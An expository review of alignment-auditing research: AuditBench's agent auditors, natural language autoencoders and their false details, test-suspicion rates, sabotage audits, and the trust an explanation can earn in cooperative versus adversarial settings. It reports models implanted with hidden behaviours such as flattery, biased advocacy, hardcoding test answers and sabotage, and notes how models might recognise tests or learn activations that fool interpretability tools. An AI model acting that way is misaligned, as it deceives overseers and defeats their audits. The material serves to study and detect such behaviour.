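Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russian interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Asking a model about its hidden behaviour rarely produces an admission.

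The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always hold ordinary conversations with the model. The researchers compared this default with 12 other configurations, each of which added one tool. At the end of a run, the agent makes ten guesses, and the run succeeds if any of them describes the hidden behaviour. With 16 runs per model, each configuration had 896 runs. The results in the revised paper include:

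| What the agent had besides conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

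In text completion, the model continues a passage outside the chat format. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's response. The helper model generates many varied prompts for these techniques. Honesty steering changes the model's activations to make it more honest. It is the only tool in the table that uses the model's internals.

White-box tools, which read or change activations, helped mainly on the easiest models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and were less resistant to confessing. White-box tools raised the average success rate on them from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations. They lowered success by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models most resistant to confessing. No tool of any kind did much better than conversation on the hardest models, which had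 learned from demonstrations and strongly resisted confessing.

These averages hide large differences between behaviours. One of the easiest models to audit criticised AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Prompting with a helper model did slightly better, at 15. No white-box tool helped with the models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. But when such a model wrote the user's side of a conversation, the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. This gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

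A tool with a low average success rate can still catch problems that other tools often miss. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that deferred to users' mistakes, compared with 17 runs using conversation alone. For models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 using conversation alone. An auditor who does not know the problem in advance can therefore benefit from several tools that miss different problems.

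Prompting may not be the best approach for every hidden behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with implanted biases and found that audits without access to internals succeeded more often when a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79), so prompting may work less well on a model that never mentions what drives its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely.

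### Why accurate evidence may not help

Some tools gave accurate evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but didn't help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One problem is that agents underuse the tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote openings that the model would probably have written anyway. A helper model improved the results by producing varied prompts automatically.

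Noise can also distract the agent. Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself.

An auditing agent may see the right evidence but fail to form the right hypothesis. One model wrote code that passed tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The agent saw relevant sparse autoencoder features, for the input and output formats of programming problems, but went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

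Auditors therefore need explanations that suggest what to investigate next. "The model may be faking test results", even with some details wrong, would have been more useful than an accurate description of input formats. This difference in usefulness may shrink as agents improve, since a more capable agent might work out what the input formats implied.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

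Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the text-writing tools from the first section, give auditors leads in plain English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one in four steps:

1. They run the model on some text and copy its activation, h, from one layer at one position.
2. A verbaliser, which is a modified copy of the model, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
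3. A reconstructor, which is a copy of the model cut off after the chosen layer, reads only the description and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation.
4. They adjust both copies to reduce the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller loss.

They report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

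1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. For example, if guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, it explains 70% of the variance. NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the description to be readable, so the two copies could develop a code that people cannot read. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write short summaries of what a language model might be thinking at the end of each. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. In some early runs without this initial training, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

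During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from writing very differently from how it did after initialisation. The researchers also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### False details and cross-checks

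*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* reports that in descriptions from the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about named people, places or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and give more weight to claims that recur at several positions. They treat the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other methods.

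In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the word "vodka" in the message, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

The researchers could not think of a question for an activation oracle that would have led to this discovery. Even if they had asked whether the model represented the user as Russian, the oracle's answer might have been a plausible guess based on the question. An NLA needs no question, so it can reveal problems the auditor has not thought of.

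In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested the model had already worked out the answer, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy rather than planning to deceive.

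It is harder to check whether a model suspects a test, because nobody can observe its belief directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of suspicion in 16% of coding tests for destructive actions, although Claude never expressed suspicion. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate tended to fall when they made tests more realistic, and that it changed as expected when they steered the model's activations towards or away from suspicion. They warn that these rates are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how strongly a model believes anything.

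#### Repeating the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave AI agents the model from the 2025 auditing game. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the underlying goal in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. NLAs helped agents connect odd behaviours to a single cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

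A success rate of 12% could still be useful if auditors can repeat the investigation. If ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. But most of the ten reports would probably be wrong, so the auditors would also need a way to recognise the right one.

### Does good reconstruction mean that a description is true?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can score well on reconstruction by identifying an activation, even if it misdescribes what the activation does. They imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without making reconstruction any worse.

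An experiment in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders?* supports this argument. The researchers initialised one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, with deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false. Only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were true after the main training, down from 21% before it. Both NLAs usually got the last word of the text right, which may give the reconstructor much of the information it needs.

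Training can still remove useless claims. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions early in the main training. The sentence was always the same, so it gave the reconstructor no information about the activation. A false claim that varies with the text can still help the reconstructor.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. For each NLA, more than 75% of the claims in its descriptions were either unsupported or contradicted by the source text. But a language model that read only the description could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. Descriptions can contain a lot of correct information alongside many false details.

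The 75% figure doesn't measure how often descriptions make false claims about the model's reasoning, because a claim can be correct without support in the text so far. For example, a description might correctly say that a model plans to end a line of poetry with "rabbit". The test is therefore more informative about invented facts than about plans or beliefs.

When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims for the Claude NLAs. Neither result suggests that training longer for reconstruction will make the descriptions more truthful. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal, which rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations instead of only recovering their average. This signal limited the growth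 in unsupported claims while preserving much of the gain in useful information.

#### Accuracy against specificity

Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check claims against the text during training. The resulting descriptions contained fewer false claims but were vaguer. For a passage about a Korean language programme's event, the original autoencoder invented links to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the corrected version mentioned an academic event, probably at a university.

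The trade-off between accuracy and specificity is a matter of degree. When Bazzani and Mossing added the reward only in a short final phase, accuracy improved substantially and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer, but they also became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. An auditor who can compare a description with the text may prefer a specific one, even if some of its details are false.

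### Do the descriptions tell auditors more than the transcript?

A true description does little to help an auditor who could learn the same thing by reading the conversation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested this by collecting unexpected behaviours from a model's responses and changing the prompts to see what caused them. For example, a model made a mistake about the range of a random-number function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" changed how often it made the mistake.

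*Would This Change Your Answer?* tested whether an AI agent given the original transcript could predict whether a particular change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the change moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it moved it by at most 15. Some agents could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, but none of these tools helped them do better than agents that only read the transcript.

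The tools helped in some cases, including the one with the random-number function, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled the agent. Their outputs usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described a causal link between them.

Karvonen and colleagues note that many of these behaviours were simple mistakes, whereas in real audits, auditors often ask what a model believed when it did something more complex. But claims about beliefs often imply claims about causes. If an NLA suggests that a model thought bypassing a permission was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it without that belief. The researchers therefore consider causal claims from such tools only suggestive evidence.

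Bazzani and Mossing found a case in which descriptions did add information. They gave texts to Qwen3-8B, another small language model, and asked it to identify the writer's age group or native language, or the historical period. The model was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the texts. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the texts alone, so a strong auditor might learn little new from these descriptions.

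They also tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training. One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint, which would also help explain the results of Karvonen and colleagues.

### When can an audit tolerate errors?

Auditors can work with many false claims if they have a reliable way to reject them. Suppose an NLA makes 100 claims and 24 are true, similar to the rate for details in the Opus 4.6 NLA. A check that accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones would leave about 22 true claims and 4 false ones, so about 85% of the remaining claims would be true. If the check instead accepted 80% of false claims, only 26% of the remaining claims would be true. Reconstruction is likely to be a poor check because false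 claims can also improve reconstruction.

Claims about a model's hidden goal are much harder to check than invented facts about a text, which auditors can catch by reading the text. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice to seek independent confirmation of NLA claims fails where auditors most need it. The organisers of an auditing game know the hidden goal, but nobody has that knowledge for a deployed model. Even the experiments on suspicion of tests show only that something in the activations distinguishes tests from real use. It could be a belief about testing or a response to artificial prompts.

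The objection is strong for beliefs and goals, but some checks on a production model are still possible. The explanation of the Russian answers led researchers to faulty training data that they could inspect. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing a claim in the description to see whether the reconstructed activation changes. If it does, auditors can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and test whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

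Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a model a prompt that asked for an odd number but indicated a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activation and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, it gave odd numbers more often. This is evidence that the activation affects the choice, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it does not show whether the activation represents a belief or just the content of the instructions.

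Auditors can check the leads an explanation gives them, but checking doesn't recover leads it misses. An NLA reads only one layer, and the choice of layer affects which leads appear. In the repeated auditing game, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd behaviours but not reward models. Describing every position is also impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens, so auditors have to choose which positions to examine. Descriptions that don't mention deception are therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

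Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over several positions to cover more text. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because its signal was concentrated in one place. But it made invented information easier to detect, as long as the averaged section was no longer than the invention. A setting that helps auditors detect one problem can therefore make another harder to find.

Researchers can also test whether an entire audit reaches the right conclusion. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent investigated models together. They identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and did not misidentify either of two harmless models as saboteurs. The sabotaging models were not trained to hide their behaviour, so the result may not extend to models that are. Two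 harmless models are also too few to estimate how often such audits raise false alarms.

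## Do audits and user trust call for different properties?

An auditor can use an explanation with many false details if there is a reliable way to check them, while a doctor with a patient waiting has much less time to check. This suggests the two need explanations with different properties, but the answer also depends on who provides the explanation and whether that person wants the receiver to learn the truth.

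### Cooperative and adversarial settings

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it share an aim, from adversarial ones, where their interests conflict. Engineers debugging their own model are in a cooperative setting. So, to a degree, are a company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it. In an adversarial setting, a bank may have to explain a loan refusal to a customer who wants to challenge it, so the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that is hard to contest.

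The bank can choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't need to lie. Bordt and colleagues demonstrate this with standard datasets. For one person in a census dataset, SHAP gave a large attribution to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest attribution to the ninth. In a dataset of German loan applicants, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.

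The bank also chooses the model. For a typical German applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for a second model that made the same decision. Finally, the bank may choose which people it compares the applicant with. If it compares a woman only with other women, SHAP with a fixed reference group gives her gender an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it.

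Bordt and colleagues also question whether such explanations can build trust. We learn to trust human experts over many exchanges, and the risk of losing that trust gives experts an incentive not to give false explanations. A bank that deals with an applicant only once has no such incentive.

An outside examiner could check the bank's explanations, but even a basic check requires running the model on chosen inputs. With that access, the examiner can measure directly whether the model treats groups differently, and Bordt and colleagues advise ignoring the bank's explanations. The source code and training data would reveal crude manipulation, but not which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

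Their experiments mostly illustrate individual cases, so we don't know how often a bank could make a damaging explanation look harmless. Some of the differences are legitimate, since two models can reach the same decision for different reasons. A regulator could reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing a method and a reference group, but the bank could still choose between equally accurate models.

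#### What the law requires

In 2022, the EU's draft AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Bordt and colleagues did not read this as a duty to explain individual decisions. They also found no general right to an explanation in the GDPR, and expected the EU Court of Justice to settle what that regulation required for automated decisions.

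The law has since moved towards individual explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR. The final AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. When an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

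These changes weaken the claim that EU law contains no such right, but not the argument about incentives, because the organisation that made the decision still provides the explanation. Günther and colleagues say the debate over what the two laws require is ongoing.

### When the model is the opposed party

Bordt and colleagues wrote about companies, not about models with hidden goals, but their argument can be extended to alignment audits. In such an audit, the auditor usually chooses the method, its settings and the data, so the model cannot pick a convenient explanation as a bank can. The exception is when the auditor asks the model about its goals or reads its written reasoning. The explanation then comes from the model itself and may leave out what matters.

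The advice to test decisions directly is also weaker when the party opposed to the auditor is the model rather than the bank. A credit model gives a test application the same score as an identical real one, but a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. An examiner looking for discrimination also knows what to measure, whereas an alignment auditor may not know what problem to look for. Evidence from a model's internals could therefore be more useful in the model's case than in the bank's.

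That evidence could become unreliable too. If developers trained a model until an interpretability tool stopped reporting problems, the model might learn to produce activations that look harmless to that tool. Even if the developers never intended to mislead anyone, they would have optimised the explanation, just like a bank that keeps adjusting its model until the explanations look acceptable.

Users and auditors can therefore each be in a cooperative or an adversarial setting. A supplier may cooperate with a doctor but not with a loan applicant. A company's own auditors share its aim of finding faults, but a regulator's auditors may face a company that wants to hide them.

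### Comparing the two uses

To find out which properties people want for different uses, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with experience of investing. Participants rated the importance of 12 properties on a five-point scale. The average ratings for two of the uses include:

| Property | Auditing a model | Making a decision with a model's help |
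|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.66 | 4.22 |
| Being open about the explanation's own limits | 4.36 | 4.24 |
| Coverage of everything the model uses | 4.28 | 3.34 |
| Showing how certain the model is | 4.06 | 4.31 |
| Input stability | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Being easy to understand | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Helping to decide what to do next | 3.34 | 3.97 |
| Agreement with what the person already knows | 3.27 | 3.43 |
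| Brevity | 2.84 | 3.09 |

The importance of coverage differs most between auditing and decision-making. Faithfulness ranks first for auditing and close to the top for decisions. Brevity ranks near the bottom for both, and the crowd workers rated it the least important of all 12 properties for making decisions, although they did want explanations to be easy to understand.

The survey collected opinions from a small sample, and people may perform better with explanations that have properties they don't ask for. In the survey, "auditing" meant tasks such as checking legal compliance, which may differ from searching for an unknown goal. The next table combines the survey with the experiments and arguments from earlier sections.

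| Property | Audit | Deciding when to trust a model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | essential for confirming a suspected fault; a partly false lead can still start an investigation | essential for judging the model's reasons | **Experiment** for detecting a known forbidden feature; **argument** for the rest |
| Coverage | high, because the omitted part may contain the fault | enough to judge this output | **Survey** and **argument** |
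| Input stability | helps to reveal general patterns, but can hide rare behaviour | helps with "what if" questions | **Argument** for audits; **experiment** for "what if" questions |
| Simplicity | limited by the auditor's time | easy to understand, though not always short | **Survey** and **argument**; **experiments** give mixed results |
| Plausibility | not an aim, because a strange explanation may reveal the fault | comprehensible, but not designed to convince | **Argument**; **experiments** show that explanations can increase acceptance of wrong answers |
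| Checkability | the auditor can test a claim on the model or its training data | the user can check the output quickly, for instance by opening a source | **Case studies** and **argument** for audits; **experiment** for sources |
| False alarm against miss | a false alarm usually costs checking time; a miss may leave a dangerous fault in place | a false alarm can lead to rejecting a good output; a miss can lead to accepting a bad one | **Argument** |

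### The case for separate desiderata

Nofshin and colleagues contrast a refused loan applicant with a bank employee who checks whether the model used illegal information. The applicant may want only the factors that mattered most, while the employee may want every detail, because even a small influence from such information could break the law.

Their experiment supports the employee's side of this contrast, because faithful explanations worked best in the task about a forbidden feature. One participant who saw sparse explanations began to doubt them because they showed zero for that feature even in examples marked as violations.

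The costs of errors also differ. Suppose a warning is correct with probability p, checking it costs c, and ignoring a correct warning costs M. If the check always gives the right answer, it is worth making when

p × M > c

If an auditor can check a lead in one hour and avoid 1,000 hours of later repairs, the lead is worth checking when it has more than a 0.1% chance of being true. If an office worker needs five minutes to check an output and would lose 50 minutes by accepting a mistake, the output is worth checking when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The auditor can therefore use a much less accurate explanation.

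### The case against

The same formula applies to a doctor and an auditor, and only the numbers differ. A doctor who could cause serious harm by accepting a wrong diagnosis should investigate even unlikely warnings if there is time. An auditor may have to ignore unlikely warnings during a rushed review before a model's release.

Auditors also have limited attention. Suppose an auditor has 40 hours and each lead takes an hour to check. A detailed explanation gives 400 leads, of which 8 are true, and a shorter one gives 40 leads, of which 4 are true. If the auditor can't tell which leads are promising, checking 40 from the long list finds 0.8 true ones on average, while checking the whole short list finds 4. The auditing agents in the AuditBench experiments had a similar problem when tools gave them distracting leads.

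Users also need faithful explanations, because an explanation unrelated to the model's reasoning gives them no sound way to judge whether to trust that reasoning. Nofshin and colleagues introduce the forbidden-feature task with the example of a loan officer who needs to know whether the model used gender before relying on its recommendation. The officer is both checking the model for a fault and deciding whether to trust it.

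### What do the task preferences show?

Tadesse and colleagues summarise earlier user studies in a table that matches tasks to properties:

| Task | Preferred property | Less important property | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model | faithfulness | low complexity | Nofshin and colleagues |
| Answering "what if" questions | robustness (input stability) | faithfulness | Nofshin and colleagues |
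| Detecting a model's biases | smoothness across features | faithfulness | Colin and colleagues |

The first and last rows differ on whether faithfulness comes first or second, even though looking for bias is a common reason to audit a model. This suggests that audits do not have a single set of desiderata. Tadesse and colleagues also write later in the same paper that detecting bias requires a more faithful and less compact explanation, which does not fit their row on bias.

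The evidence for that row comes from a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In this experiment, Colin and colleagues showed people images with the classifier's predictions and, for most groups, a map of the important pixels. They then asked people to predict its output for new images without a map. The scores below compare each group's accuracy with that of people who never saw a map, so 1.34 means 34% higher:

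| Type of map | Score | Significantly better than no map? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | yes |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | yes |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | no |
| Gradient | 1.06 | no |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | no |

Some evidence supports putting faithfulness second. The raw gradient is perfectly faithful if we measure faithfulness by distance from the gradient, as Tadesse and colleagues do, but it was one of the least useful maps. Colin and colleagues instead measured faithfulness by removing important pixels, and this measure did not predict which maps would help people either.

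But the experiment doesn't show that smoothness was the reason, because Colin and colleagues did not vary or measure it. They did estimate the complexity of the maps from how well they compressed as image files, and on this task the less complex maps tended to be more useful. SmoothGrad's score is also weak evidence for smoothness across features, because Tadesse and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad does not improve it. In another task, classifying leaves, the raw gradient and SmoothGrad had the same score, 1.13.

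The rows on auditing and bias may also conflict because they concern different questions. The forbidden-feature task is to determine whether the model used one known feature for one decision, so a small non-zero number matters. The husky task is to discover a general pattern in the model's decisions, so people benefit from a map that makes the pattern obvious. An alignment audit can include both kinds of task, since auditors first need an idea of what might be wrong and then accurate evidence to confirm or reject it.

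Lee and colleagues likewise argue that the standard for an interpretability claim depends on the claim's purpose. To fix a known fault, developers need a claim that an experiment could disprove. To find a fault that nobody has defined in advance, they need a method that identifies the same mechanism each time. To anticipate future failures, they need predictive claims.

Trust can also involve different questions. Someone learning what a new system can do needs to know about the system in general, while someone deciding whether to follow one output needs to know about that case. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, ease of understanding tied for first, ahead of faithfulness, when people were assessing a system's abilities. The question someone is trying to answer may therefore be a better guide to the right properties than whether they are an auditor or a user.

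### One explanation or several?

One explanation can serve both audits and user trust when the model's behaviour is simple. If a credit model's score is a weighted sum of only two features, a list of the two weights is short enough for a loan officer and complete enough for an auditor.

More complicated models may need separate explanations. In the "what if" experiment, the overall slope was 20 but the local slope could be steeply negative, so no single number can describe both. An explanation could instead report "20 over large changes, −60 near this input", as long as it labels each number with the question it answers.

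A layered explanation starts with a short account and lets people ask for more. The short account must not contradict the full one. The sparse explanations in the forbidden-feature task showed zero for every feature they left out, which people could read as "not used". Writing "not shown" instead would have kept the list short without making a false claim, and an auditor would have known to look at the next layer.

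Layers can also limit who sees what. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) discuss giving institutions different amounts of information according to their roles, since full transparency can expose trade secrets or create security risks. They also warn about "explanation theater", convincing stories about a model that fail under scrutiny and could give auditors false confidence. They argue for designing models with auditing in mind, but do not test role-based access.

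In an adversarial setting, adding layers of explanation is not enough if the provider writes all of them. The EU Court of Justice already allows a form of layering in which disputed trade secrets go first to an authority or court. But Bordt and colleagues' argument implies that an authority that wants to know whether a model discriminates needs permission to run it, not just a longer explanation from the company.
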